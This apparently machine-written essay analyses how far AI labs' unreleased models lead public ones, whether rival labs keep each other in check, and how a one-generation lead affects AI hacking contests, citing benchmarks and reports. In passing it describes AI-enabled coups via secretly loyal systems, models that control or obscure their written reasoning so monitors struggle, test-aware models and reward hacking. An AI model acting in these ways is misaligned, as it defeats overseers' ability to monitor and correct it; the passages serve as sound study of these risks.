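Dates are easier to interpret than scores, though most give only a minimum length for the gap. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for at least six weeks when the company announced it in April 2026. The selected organisations may have waited only those six weeks, but most defenders waited at least three and a half months, until the June release.

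The date of an outside test gives another minimum for the gap. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, in a text also included in the model's system card. METR's longer study of Anthropic, from 5 November, calls the version it had tested "Model 3 Early", and 新智元 lists Model 3 among the models still unreleased at that point. At least six weeks passed between a working version and release. Anthropic may have kept training the model during that time, so its staff did not necessarily have the finished product in September.

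OpenAI has kept models internal for longer. It used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and said in July 2025 that the model that achieved a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems would also stay internal for months. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. By November, computer scientists outside the company were doing research with a later version of Astra.

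These periods show no steady trend. The shortest are minimums, and the longest are for models that a company had a particular reason to hold back or did not think ready. They show that waits of six weeks to six months are ordinary. In the illustration with a 30-day attack and a 3-day defence, a defender could tolerate a lag of less than 27 days. Every documented period is longer than that, but Model 2's lead, at 19 to 38 days, could be shorter or longer.

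### The reports of November 2026

On 24 November, the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported a much larger gap. According to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

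OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company disputed the size of the gap in its reply.

People who work with the models every day can judge them better than outsiders can, and two dozen sources are more credible than one. But the sources are anonymous, "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and the people most worried about a model are the most likely to talk to a journalist about it. The reports can also be true without contradicting the index. They include OpenAI, which the Anthropic figures do not cover, and they came almost three weeks after METR's study, so they may describe a newer model. Employees may also be describing what a model does with unlimited computing power and few safeguards,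 which a standard test does not capture.

If the companies decided never to release such models, converting their lead into a number of weeks would no longer make sense, because the public's lag would keep growing until another company released an equally strong model.

### Proofs by unreleased and public models

Outsiders can check the evidence from mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Mills writes that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of other problems.

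Public models have also solved old problems. By July 2026, someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample takes very little time to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month that the three credited the main ideas to OpenAI's public model 6.2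 Astra.

The Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem, and no public model is known to have done anything equal to it. But a problem's fame is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. A conjecture can stay open for decades because nobody looked in the right place, and a model can settle it with one example. A laboratory also chooses which problems to attempt and how much computing power to use, and it has a strong incentive to announce successes. The proofs therefore show that unreleased models can do extraordinary work, and the results from public models show that customers are not generations behind in every kind of mathematics, but the gap in months cannot be calculated from either.

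A fairer comparison would give a public model the same problem and the same computing power. But once a proof is published, later models may have been trained on it, so a public model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis next spring will not show much about how far behind the model was. Researchers would need problems that nobody has solved and a laboratory willing to run both models on them at the same time.

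### Why the gap changes

The gap grows while a laboratory trains and tests a new model, then shrinks on the day of release. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every eight weeks and tests each for six weeks before releasing it. Its staff have one more model than the public for six weeks out of every eight, and the same models for the other two. If faster research then produces a model every four weeks but testing still takes six, the public is one model behind half the time and two behind the other half.

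Anthropic's 2026 schedule was close to this. 新智元 reports that the company finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. On 5 November, Models 3 and 4 were both still internal. The release of Mythos 5.2 a few days later would have left the public one model behind. Someone who measured the gap on 4 November and again on 10 November could have reached quite different conclusions about whether the gap was widening.

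The gap also depends on the task. METR found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the public Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result. It based this mainly on a challenge to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. The training method partly explains this unevenness. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that pass a test, so it improves most easily where good tests exist. Such tests exist for mathematics, programming and hacking, but not for choosing a research direction. New internal models are therefore likely to pull ahead of released ones first in hacking, one of the fields where such a lead is most dangerous for defenders.

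Safeguards widen the gap further in hacking and biology. A public model may refuse to write an attack program that a helpful-only version would write, and it may refuse a defender who needs to test a hospital's network just as it would a criminal. No index measures the gap that matters to that defender, which is between what the internal model can do and what the public model will do.

Tests also stop measuring improvement once models solve nearly every problem, because two such models will get similar scores however much they differ on harder problems. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of automated research because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

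### What outsiders cannot see

The amount of computing power behind each answer is usually invisible. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a certain problem in one attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. A customer who can afford one attempt will almost certainly fail. A laboratory that makes 100 independent attempts succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

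Both used the same model. An outsider who saw only the solution might conclude that the laboratory had a much stronger one. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the example shows why an outsider cannot tell from a proof alone whether it came from a better model or a larger budget. In a contest, the difference may not matter to a side with both a weaker model and a smaller budget. It does affect the remedy, because a defender can buy more attempts with a public model but cannot buy access to an unreleased one.

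Outsiders also don't know how many models exist. 新智元's list from METR's appendix includes one that Anthropic trained in 2022 and never released, identified only as "Unreleased 2022". It may be the model that an Anthropic employee later compared to ChatGPT. Most of the exploratory versions that the company described to Axios have left no public trace.

Even a careful report is out of date by the time it appears. Anthropic's August report came out 30 days after the date it covered. At 29 points a year, the index rises about 2.4 points in 30 days, more than Model 2's lead over Mythos 5. The report described the company's lead as of mid-July, when an even stronger model may already have been in training.

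The public version may also leave out doubts that matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling was one of the company's warning signs. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

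METR saw far more than the public did. According to Bot Mutiny, its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable commercial motive and possibly a good safety motive.

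Anthropic at least published a report and gave METR access. If a company does neither, its internal models could be three weeks or a year ahead of its released ones, and outsiders would have to infer the gap from its announcements, leaks and later releases.

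## Observations of how close rival laboratories' internal models are

Optimists can accept that publicly available models are weeks or months behind internal ones and still argue that rival laboratories' internal models keep one another in check. Whether this works depends on how close the internal models are in capability, and on whether a balance among a few companies protects anyone outside them.

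### Two refutations of one hypothesis

Outsiders rarely get to compare two unreleased models. They had a chance in October 2026, when internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture in computer science.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule, or to show that none exists. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and every extra switch doubles the number. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no method can avoid this exponential growth (许, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, 2026). The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) avoids it,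 because the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than the number of switches.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | An internal Claude model finds the core algorithm | – |
| Before 26 October | Researchers work with Claude on the presentation | Three outside academics study the proof and write a clearer version |
| 26 October | Posts its paper at 10.12 pm, California time | Releases its paper and a computer-checkable version |

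*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's release. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) confirms that both companies announced their results on 26 October.

The date of OpenAI's discovery is less clear. It must be some time before the release, because the company first sent the proof to Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, who recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group had to rewrite it.

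Either result could in principle have prompted the other. OpenAI did not ask the three academics to sign a confidentiality agreement, so news of its result could have spread, but it would have had to reach Anthropic before 16 October to prompt Anthropic's. If OpenAI had instead heard about Anthropic's result, it would have had ten days to find a proof and have outside experts rework it. Anthropic describes the discoveries as independent and concurrent, though it cannot know everything that reached OpenAI.

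The shared publication date is weaker evidence, because Anthropic may have hurried to publish on the same day as OpenAI. Anthropic had been holding its algorithm for ten days, and its paper mentions OpenAI's result, so it finished the paper after hearing about that result.

An earlier case shows how quickly a laboratory can act on a hint. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The effort had begun only on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Next Web reported that it took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpoge had been working on related problems. OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how its work started, but on either account the proof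 took no more than about a week.

A rival that heard a rumour about the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have learned that the problem was worth its computing power, and that it should look for a fast algorithm instead of trying to prove that none exists. So even if one company did prompt the other, the second company's model was still strong enough to find the algorithm. The comparison would be invalid only if the method itself had leaked.

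The comparison is also weak because a problem that both models solve shows only a minimum level of ability for each, and one of them might have been able to solve it months earlier. Anthropic's model needed only 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) and no human input. At an illustrative $40 per million tokens, that costs $560, not counting any failed attempts, so the problem may have been well within the model's ability.

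Such coincidences are also unsurprising when laboratories solve many problems. Suppose two companies each solve the same 20 problems at random times within a year. For any given problem, the chance that they solve it within ten days of each other is roughly 5 or 6 per cent, so about one such pair would be expected among the 20. The twin refutations make it unlikely that either company was a whole generation behind in mathematics, but they cannot show that the two were within days of each other.

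### What perplexity measures

A month later, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist offered a more systematic comparison in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives figures for how well successive OpenAI models predict text. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

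In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It assigns a probability to every possible token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss.

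According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. Models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

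The measure is practical for setting a limit because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not reach a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and is available before the later stages of training begin. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then falls steeply. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that this shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

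### The two companies' figures

Pachocki admitted that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table's figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's capability index, which also covers OpenAI's released models.

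| Company | Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI | Internal, November | 0.732 | unknown |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
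| Anthropic | Internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's lower losses therefore do not mean that its models are better. Both curves show that in November the company had an internal model clearly better than anything it sold. Kaplan confirmed that Anthropic's model, which had a loss of 0.225, was the strongest it was using internally.

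Anthropic's November model leads Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, by 6.9 points on the index, or roughly 87 days at the pace of 29 points a year from METR's study. That pace is only approximate here because Anthropic seems to have revised the index since that study (Opus 5.5 has risen from 174.5 to 177.4). Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, or 42 a year, and at that pace the lead is about 60 days. Both estimates are larger than Model 2's lead in July.

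GPT-6.2 Astra scores 3 points below Fable 5.2 on the index, a gap equivalent to 26 to 38 days. This probably exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration customers get. Anthropic has no index score for OpenAI's November model. If that model leads Astra by as much as Anthropic's unreleased model leads Fable 5.2, the two companies' best internal models are also 26 to 38 days apart.

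In the earlier illustration, a defender could tolerate a lag of less than 27 days. Two companies that most people would consider equal might therefore be too far apart for the follower to defend itself. A defender using the best public model would be 60 to 87 days behind and could not finish in time without preparation or early access.

### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan finds loss useful for research but thinks it would make a poor limit. Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss, though o3 scored 22 points higher on the index, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

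Open-weight models show the same effect. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that models with equal perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this applies to the leading laboratories, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

The measure is also easy to manipulate. A developer could get a worse loss without a worse final product by changing how it winds down pretraining or adding a second training objective. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. To get a worse score on the capability index, it would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results, and an auditor could more easily catch the lie.

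Finally, Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic compared four models that went through the later stages of training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell with size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and then 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was taking a test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

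These objections also limit what the curves show about the balance between laboratories. A company could appear level with its rival on loss but be well ahead in ability, or make its loss look worse to hide a lead. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 but that improvement in its index scores had not sped up nearly as much, so nobody can reliably convert between loss and index scores. Kaplan would combine loss with capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

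### How soon others matched Mythos Preview

How close rival laboratories appear to be depends on the test. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 points at its release on 23 April 2026, the same month as Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, the first Anthropic model in Mythos Preview's class on general sale, scored 162.5 on 9 June. Both scores have a margin of error of about three points either way, so on this measure OpenAI was level with Anthropic within weeks.

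Anthropic led on other tests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Fable 5 scored 72.9 per cent on a programming test, compared with 64.3 for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's public scores may understate its ability, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.5 points above Fable 5 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI therefore needed somewhere between a few weeks and seven months to match Mythos Preview in general ability. These comparisons do not show when it matched the model in hacking, the skill for which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

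Google also seems to be close. In late October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a benchmark index two weeks after Google's previous model. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use it yet. Google was not part of the exchange of loss figures, so its most advanced internal models are harder to judge than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even less is known about Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories, which the two companies' figures do not cover. Computing power provides some indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts computing commitments at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, and calls the frontier a two-horse race.

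A laboratory with a smaller budget may still train a strong model. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A laboratory with few chips might therefore copy a known advance fairly soon but struggle to make the next one first.

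### How matched laboratories could restrain one another

If the leading laboratories are close enough to defend themselves, people outside them could benefit too. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to a rival that sells an equally good one, so competition pushes companies to release better models. A rival laboratory can also find many of the software flaws that an attacker's model would find, and publish patches that protect people who have neither model. And a government that suspects one company's AI of giving false advice can check that advice using another company's AI.

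Close rivals may also be able to agree on restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who can test unreleased models with access similar to an employee's. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay is longer than Anthropic's estimated lead over OpenAI of 26 to 38 days. Anthropic would not necessarily lose that whole lead, because a delay in pretraining does not stop other progress, but the decision shows that a leader with a close rival does not always race as hard as it can.

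All these benefits depend on a rival choosing to help. The public gains nothing from a standoff between two companies that each secure only their own data centres.

### Exclusive access and hidden growth

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Anyone seizing power by force has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, all of whom could refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties that inspection doesn't detect, and a few people having exclusive access to much better AI for hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy.

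Such a coup targets a government, and a rival laboratory may be unharmed until it is over. Parity between companies also does not affect who may use the model inside each one. If a chief executive can direct thousands of copies without anyone else seeing the instructions, a rival's equally strong model does not change that. The danger is greater if the plotter is a head of state, who can put legal pressure on every laboratory in the country.

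Defenders of the balance can answer that access is not exclusive when several companies have it. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among independent parties, so that no small group has sole use of them. A parliament or court with help from a second laboratory would be much harder to overwhelm. But this only works if the second laboratory knows about the plot, wants to stop it and is free to act. It also works better against exclusive access than against secret loyalties, because an army could buy a compromised system from one company without ever letting a competitor inspect it.

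The Apollo Research study of internal deployment describes a slower danger, in which a company that automates its own research could build up great economic power out of public sight and might use it to weaken democratic institutions before anyone noticed. Rivals doing the same would be little help, because two companies that both double their strength every month stay balanced with each other while leaving everyone else behind.

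Such growth may be hard to conceal completely because it requires chips, electricity and staff. More than two dozen people have already told Mills about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have also published loss figures for models nobody else can use, but they did so voluntarily, and either could stop just when its lead became dangerous.

### Collusion

If there are only a few laboratories, they might also prefer cooperation to rivalry. Two companies need only one agreement to end the competition, whereas five companies form ten pairs that must all cooperate. In an invented example, each of two companies earns 10 a month by selling older models and keeping its best one private. A company that breaks the agreement earns 18 in the first month, but its rival then releases its model too, and each earns 6 a month from then on. The company that broke the agreement gains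 8 once and loses 4 in every later month, so it is worse off after more than two such months. A company that gives enough weight to later earnings therefore keeps the agreement.

Greater openness between laboratories would make them less likely to misjudge each other's strength, but it would also make a cartel easier to enforce, because each laboratory could quickly see what the others have. An inspector who reports to the public as well as to the companies would reduce this problem.

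Outsiders could lose access to the most advanced AI even without a secret deal. Mills reports that some people see a solution to its dangers in keeping it inside the top companies and giving outsiders only products for business, science and other fields. If both companies did this out of sincere concern for safety, competition would no longer drive improvements in the best publicly available models.

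Greed and outside competition work against a two-company cartel. Google, Meta or a Chinese laboratory could take the customers it turned away. In June 2026, after Anthropic and the US government had each restricted access to frontier models, The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* reported that many businesses and states were speeding up efforts to get AI that nobody else could shut off. But newcomers cannot always use the leader's products to catch up. Anthropic has a safeguard that switches users to a weaker Opus model when they try to develop frontier language models.

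### Shared failures

Even laboratories that sincerely oppose each other may fail together. Suppose two companies each use their own model to look for signs of an attack, and each model misses one attack in ten. Both models miss one attack in a hundred if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same attacks, in which case the second laboratory adds no protection. Real models lie somewhere between these two cases.

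The leading companies use similar methods, and some of their problems look similar. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less readable, while Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Both changes make the models harder to monitor. The companies also share security weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that both build mainly on Slack, the workplace messaging service, and that in October a team of authorised testers broke into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software. A single flaw of this kind could let the same thief into both laboratories.

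The two companies use similar methods but different data and rewards, so one company's model may well catch some errors that the other's misses. Kaplan also expects monitoring models to become stronger as pretraining improves. Researchers could measure how much the two companies' internal models overlap in what they miss by giving them the same planted attacks and counting how many escape both. An outside group could run this test on the released models today, but it would need both companies' permission to test the internal ones.

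## Experiments on what one model generation decides in a contest

A defender whose model is one generation behind the attacker's might lose almost every time, or hardly more often than a defender with an equal model. The gap in weeks or index points alone is not enough to predict which, because the result also depends on the kind of contest. Researchers have tested successive models on the same attacks and have had AI agents compete in hacking and bargaining, but they have rarely given the two sides unequal models.

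### From a gap in strength to a result

Chess has a standard way of turning a difference in strength into an expected result. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, and the stronger player's average score depends only on the rating gap, *d*:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400))

| Rating gap | Stronger player's score | Weaker player's score |
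|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 36% |
| 200 points | 76% | 24% |
| 400 points | 91% | 9% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues use this same S-shaped curve for a race between two states. A player rated 100 points lower still takes more than a third of the available game points, so a lead of that size rarely decides a single game.

In chess both players need the same thing. In an attack on a network, the attacker needs one success and the defender has to stop every attempt. As in the earlier example of repeated attempts at one problem, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p*, is

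1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a new model raises an attacker's success rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. This makes little difference in a single attempt, because the defence holds at least 99 per cent of the time with either model. Over 100 attempts, however, the new model raises the chance of a break-in from 10 to 63 per cent. An attacker with the older model can also reach 63 per cent by making 1,000 attempts, so more attempts can make up for a lower success rate unless that rate is zero.

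Real attackers cannot always keep trying. Suppose the defender notices each failed attempt with probability *c* and then shuts the attacker out for good. However patient the attacker is, its overall chance of getting in is now

*p* ÷ (*p* + *c* × (1 − *p*))

If *c* is 5 per cent, an attacker with a 1 per cent success rate gets in 17 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent rate gets in 69 per cent. Persistence no longer makes up for a weaker model, so good monitoring reduces both attackers' chances but makes the difference between their models matter more.

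### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same tasks

The best-documented step between two generations is Anthropic's, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested both on a simulated attack on a company network. The attacker starts inside the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over completely, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 never finished and averaged 16 steps. The three complete successes are weak evidence on their own, because if the two models were equally good, all three would still come from Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten.

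AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, an attack on industrial controls that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A model generation is therefore a rough unit, since a model can change noticeably between checkpoints.

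The difference was much larger when the models had to write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to take control of a system. The Firefox figures come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and the other two rows come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

| Working exploits | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
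|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the Firefox browser | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym (898 known flaws) | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench (41 known flaws) | 0 | 21 |

Anthropic ran all these trials on its own models, but university researchers led the work on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and the ExploitBench team verified the results on its benchmark. On ExploitGym, the odds of success rose about 12-fold from one model to the next. If all 898 flaws were equally hard, that would equal a gap of about 440 Elo points. The target is fixed software that does not respond to attacks, so the figure does not predict how often Mythos Preview would defeat a defender.

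Opus 4.6 never gained full control on ExploitBench, despite six attempts at each flaw. This may matter more than the ratio on ExploitGym, because repeated attempts help only a model that sometimes succeeds. Better tools may still help. The only other entry to gain full control used its developer's own software around the model, and it succeeded on 2 of the 41 flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend. Most of these tests measure skill at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them. Companies that used the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, reported far more flaws than before, but they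 had also started spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

This distinction favours defenders, because attackers have to exploit the flaws they find, while defenders only have to repair them. If Mythos Preview's lead was mainly in exploitation, defenders with Opus 4.6 were less exposed than the score of 21 to 0 implies. Carlini and colleagues had written a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Skill at exploitation still helps defenders somewhat, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and saves engineers from investigating false alarms.

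### Attacks that nobody resists

None of these tests includes an opponent. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In terms of the formula above, *c* is zero and the attacker can retry until its budget runs out. The results measure skill at attacking, and could overstate or understate what that skill would achieve in a contest.

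Ordinary protections can make attackers succeed much less often. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether a model that has already broken into a system can keep its access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 52 of 128 tasks with the system's built-in security controls off and on 17 with them on. None of the other models did better with the controls on. They often treated a blocked action as a routine error and did not look for a way around the block.

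Two attackers that do equally well on an undefended network may perform differently against a competent security team. In *ZERO-APT* (2026), the paper's own attack system and Anthropic's Claude Code each succeeded 94 per cent of the time against an AI defender that was almost blind. Against two more capable defenders, Claude Code's success rate was 14 and 15 percentage points lower than that of the paper's system.

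### Agents that attack and defend

In hacking competitions, each side has an opponent who responds. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team had 15 minutes to protect a vulnerable computer and break into the other team's identical one. Both teams used Claude Sonnet 4, so the matches compare attack with defence when neither side has a better model.

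Of the 46 teams, 13 broke into the opponent's computer and 25 repaired at least one flaw in their own, so defence was clearly easier if any repair counts as a success. Only 11 teams repaired a flaw and kept their services running throughout, and only 7 of those also kept intruders out. Neither figure differs significantly from the 13 successful attacks, but 46 teams are too few to show that attack and defence are equally hard. For the comparison of 11 with 13, the data are consistent with anything from an advantage of 14 percentage points for defence to one of 22 percentage points for attack. More than half of the matches were draws.

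*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) tested GPT-5 against alias1, a model from the benchmark's developers, on ten computers for 20 minutes each. GPT-5 won four matches, drew four and lost two, for a score of 60 per cent, which corresponds to about 70 Elo points. This result is compatible with no difference between the models, because two equal players would split six matches with a winner at least this unevenly more than two thirds of the time.

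*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the contest at issue. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a small model that a company can run on its own machines. In the first three rows, the attacker collected "flags", hidden files that prove it got in. In the last two, it tried to take control of as many computers as possible.

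| Contest | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, defender on one computer | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Small network, defender controls every computer | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Large network, defender controls every computer | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Military exercise | 16 computers | 0 | 0 |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 computers | 45% fewer | 11 of 13 |

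In the first four rows, the choice of defending model made no difference. The model alias2-mini defended as well as Opus 4.6, one of the strongest available, despite having almost no ability to attack. When the two attacked similar networks, alias2-mini captured none of 164 flags and Opus 4.6 captured 67. On the small network, the defender's position mattered instead, since a defender on one computer could not protect the others, while one that controlled all of them stopped the attack completely.

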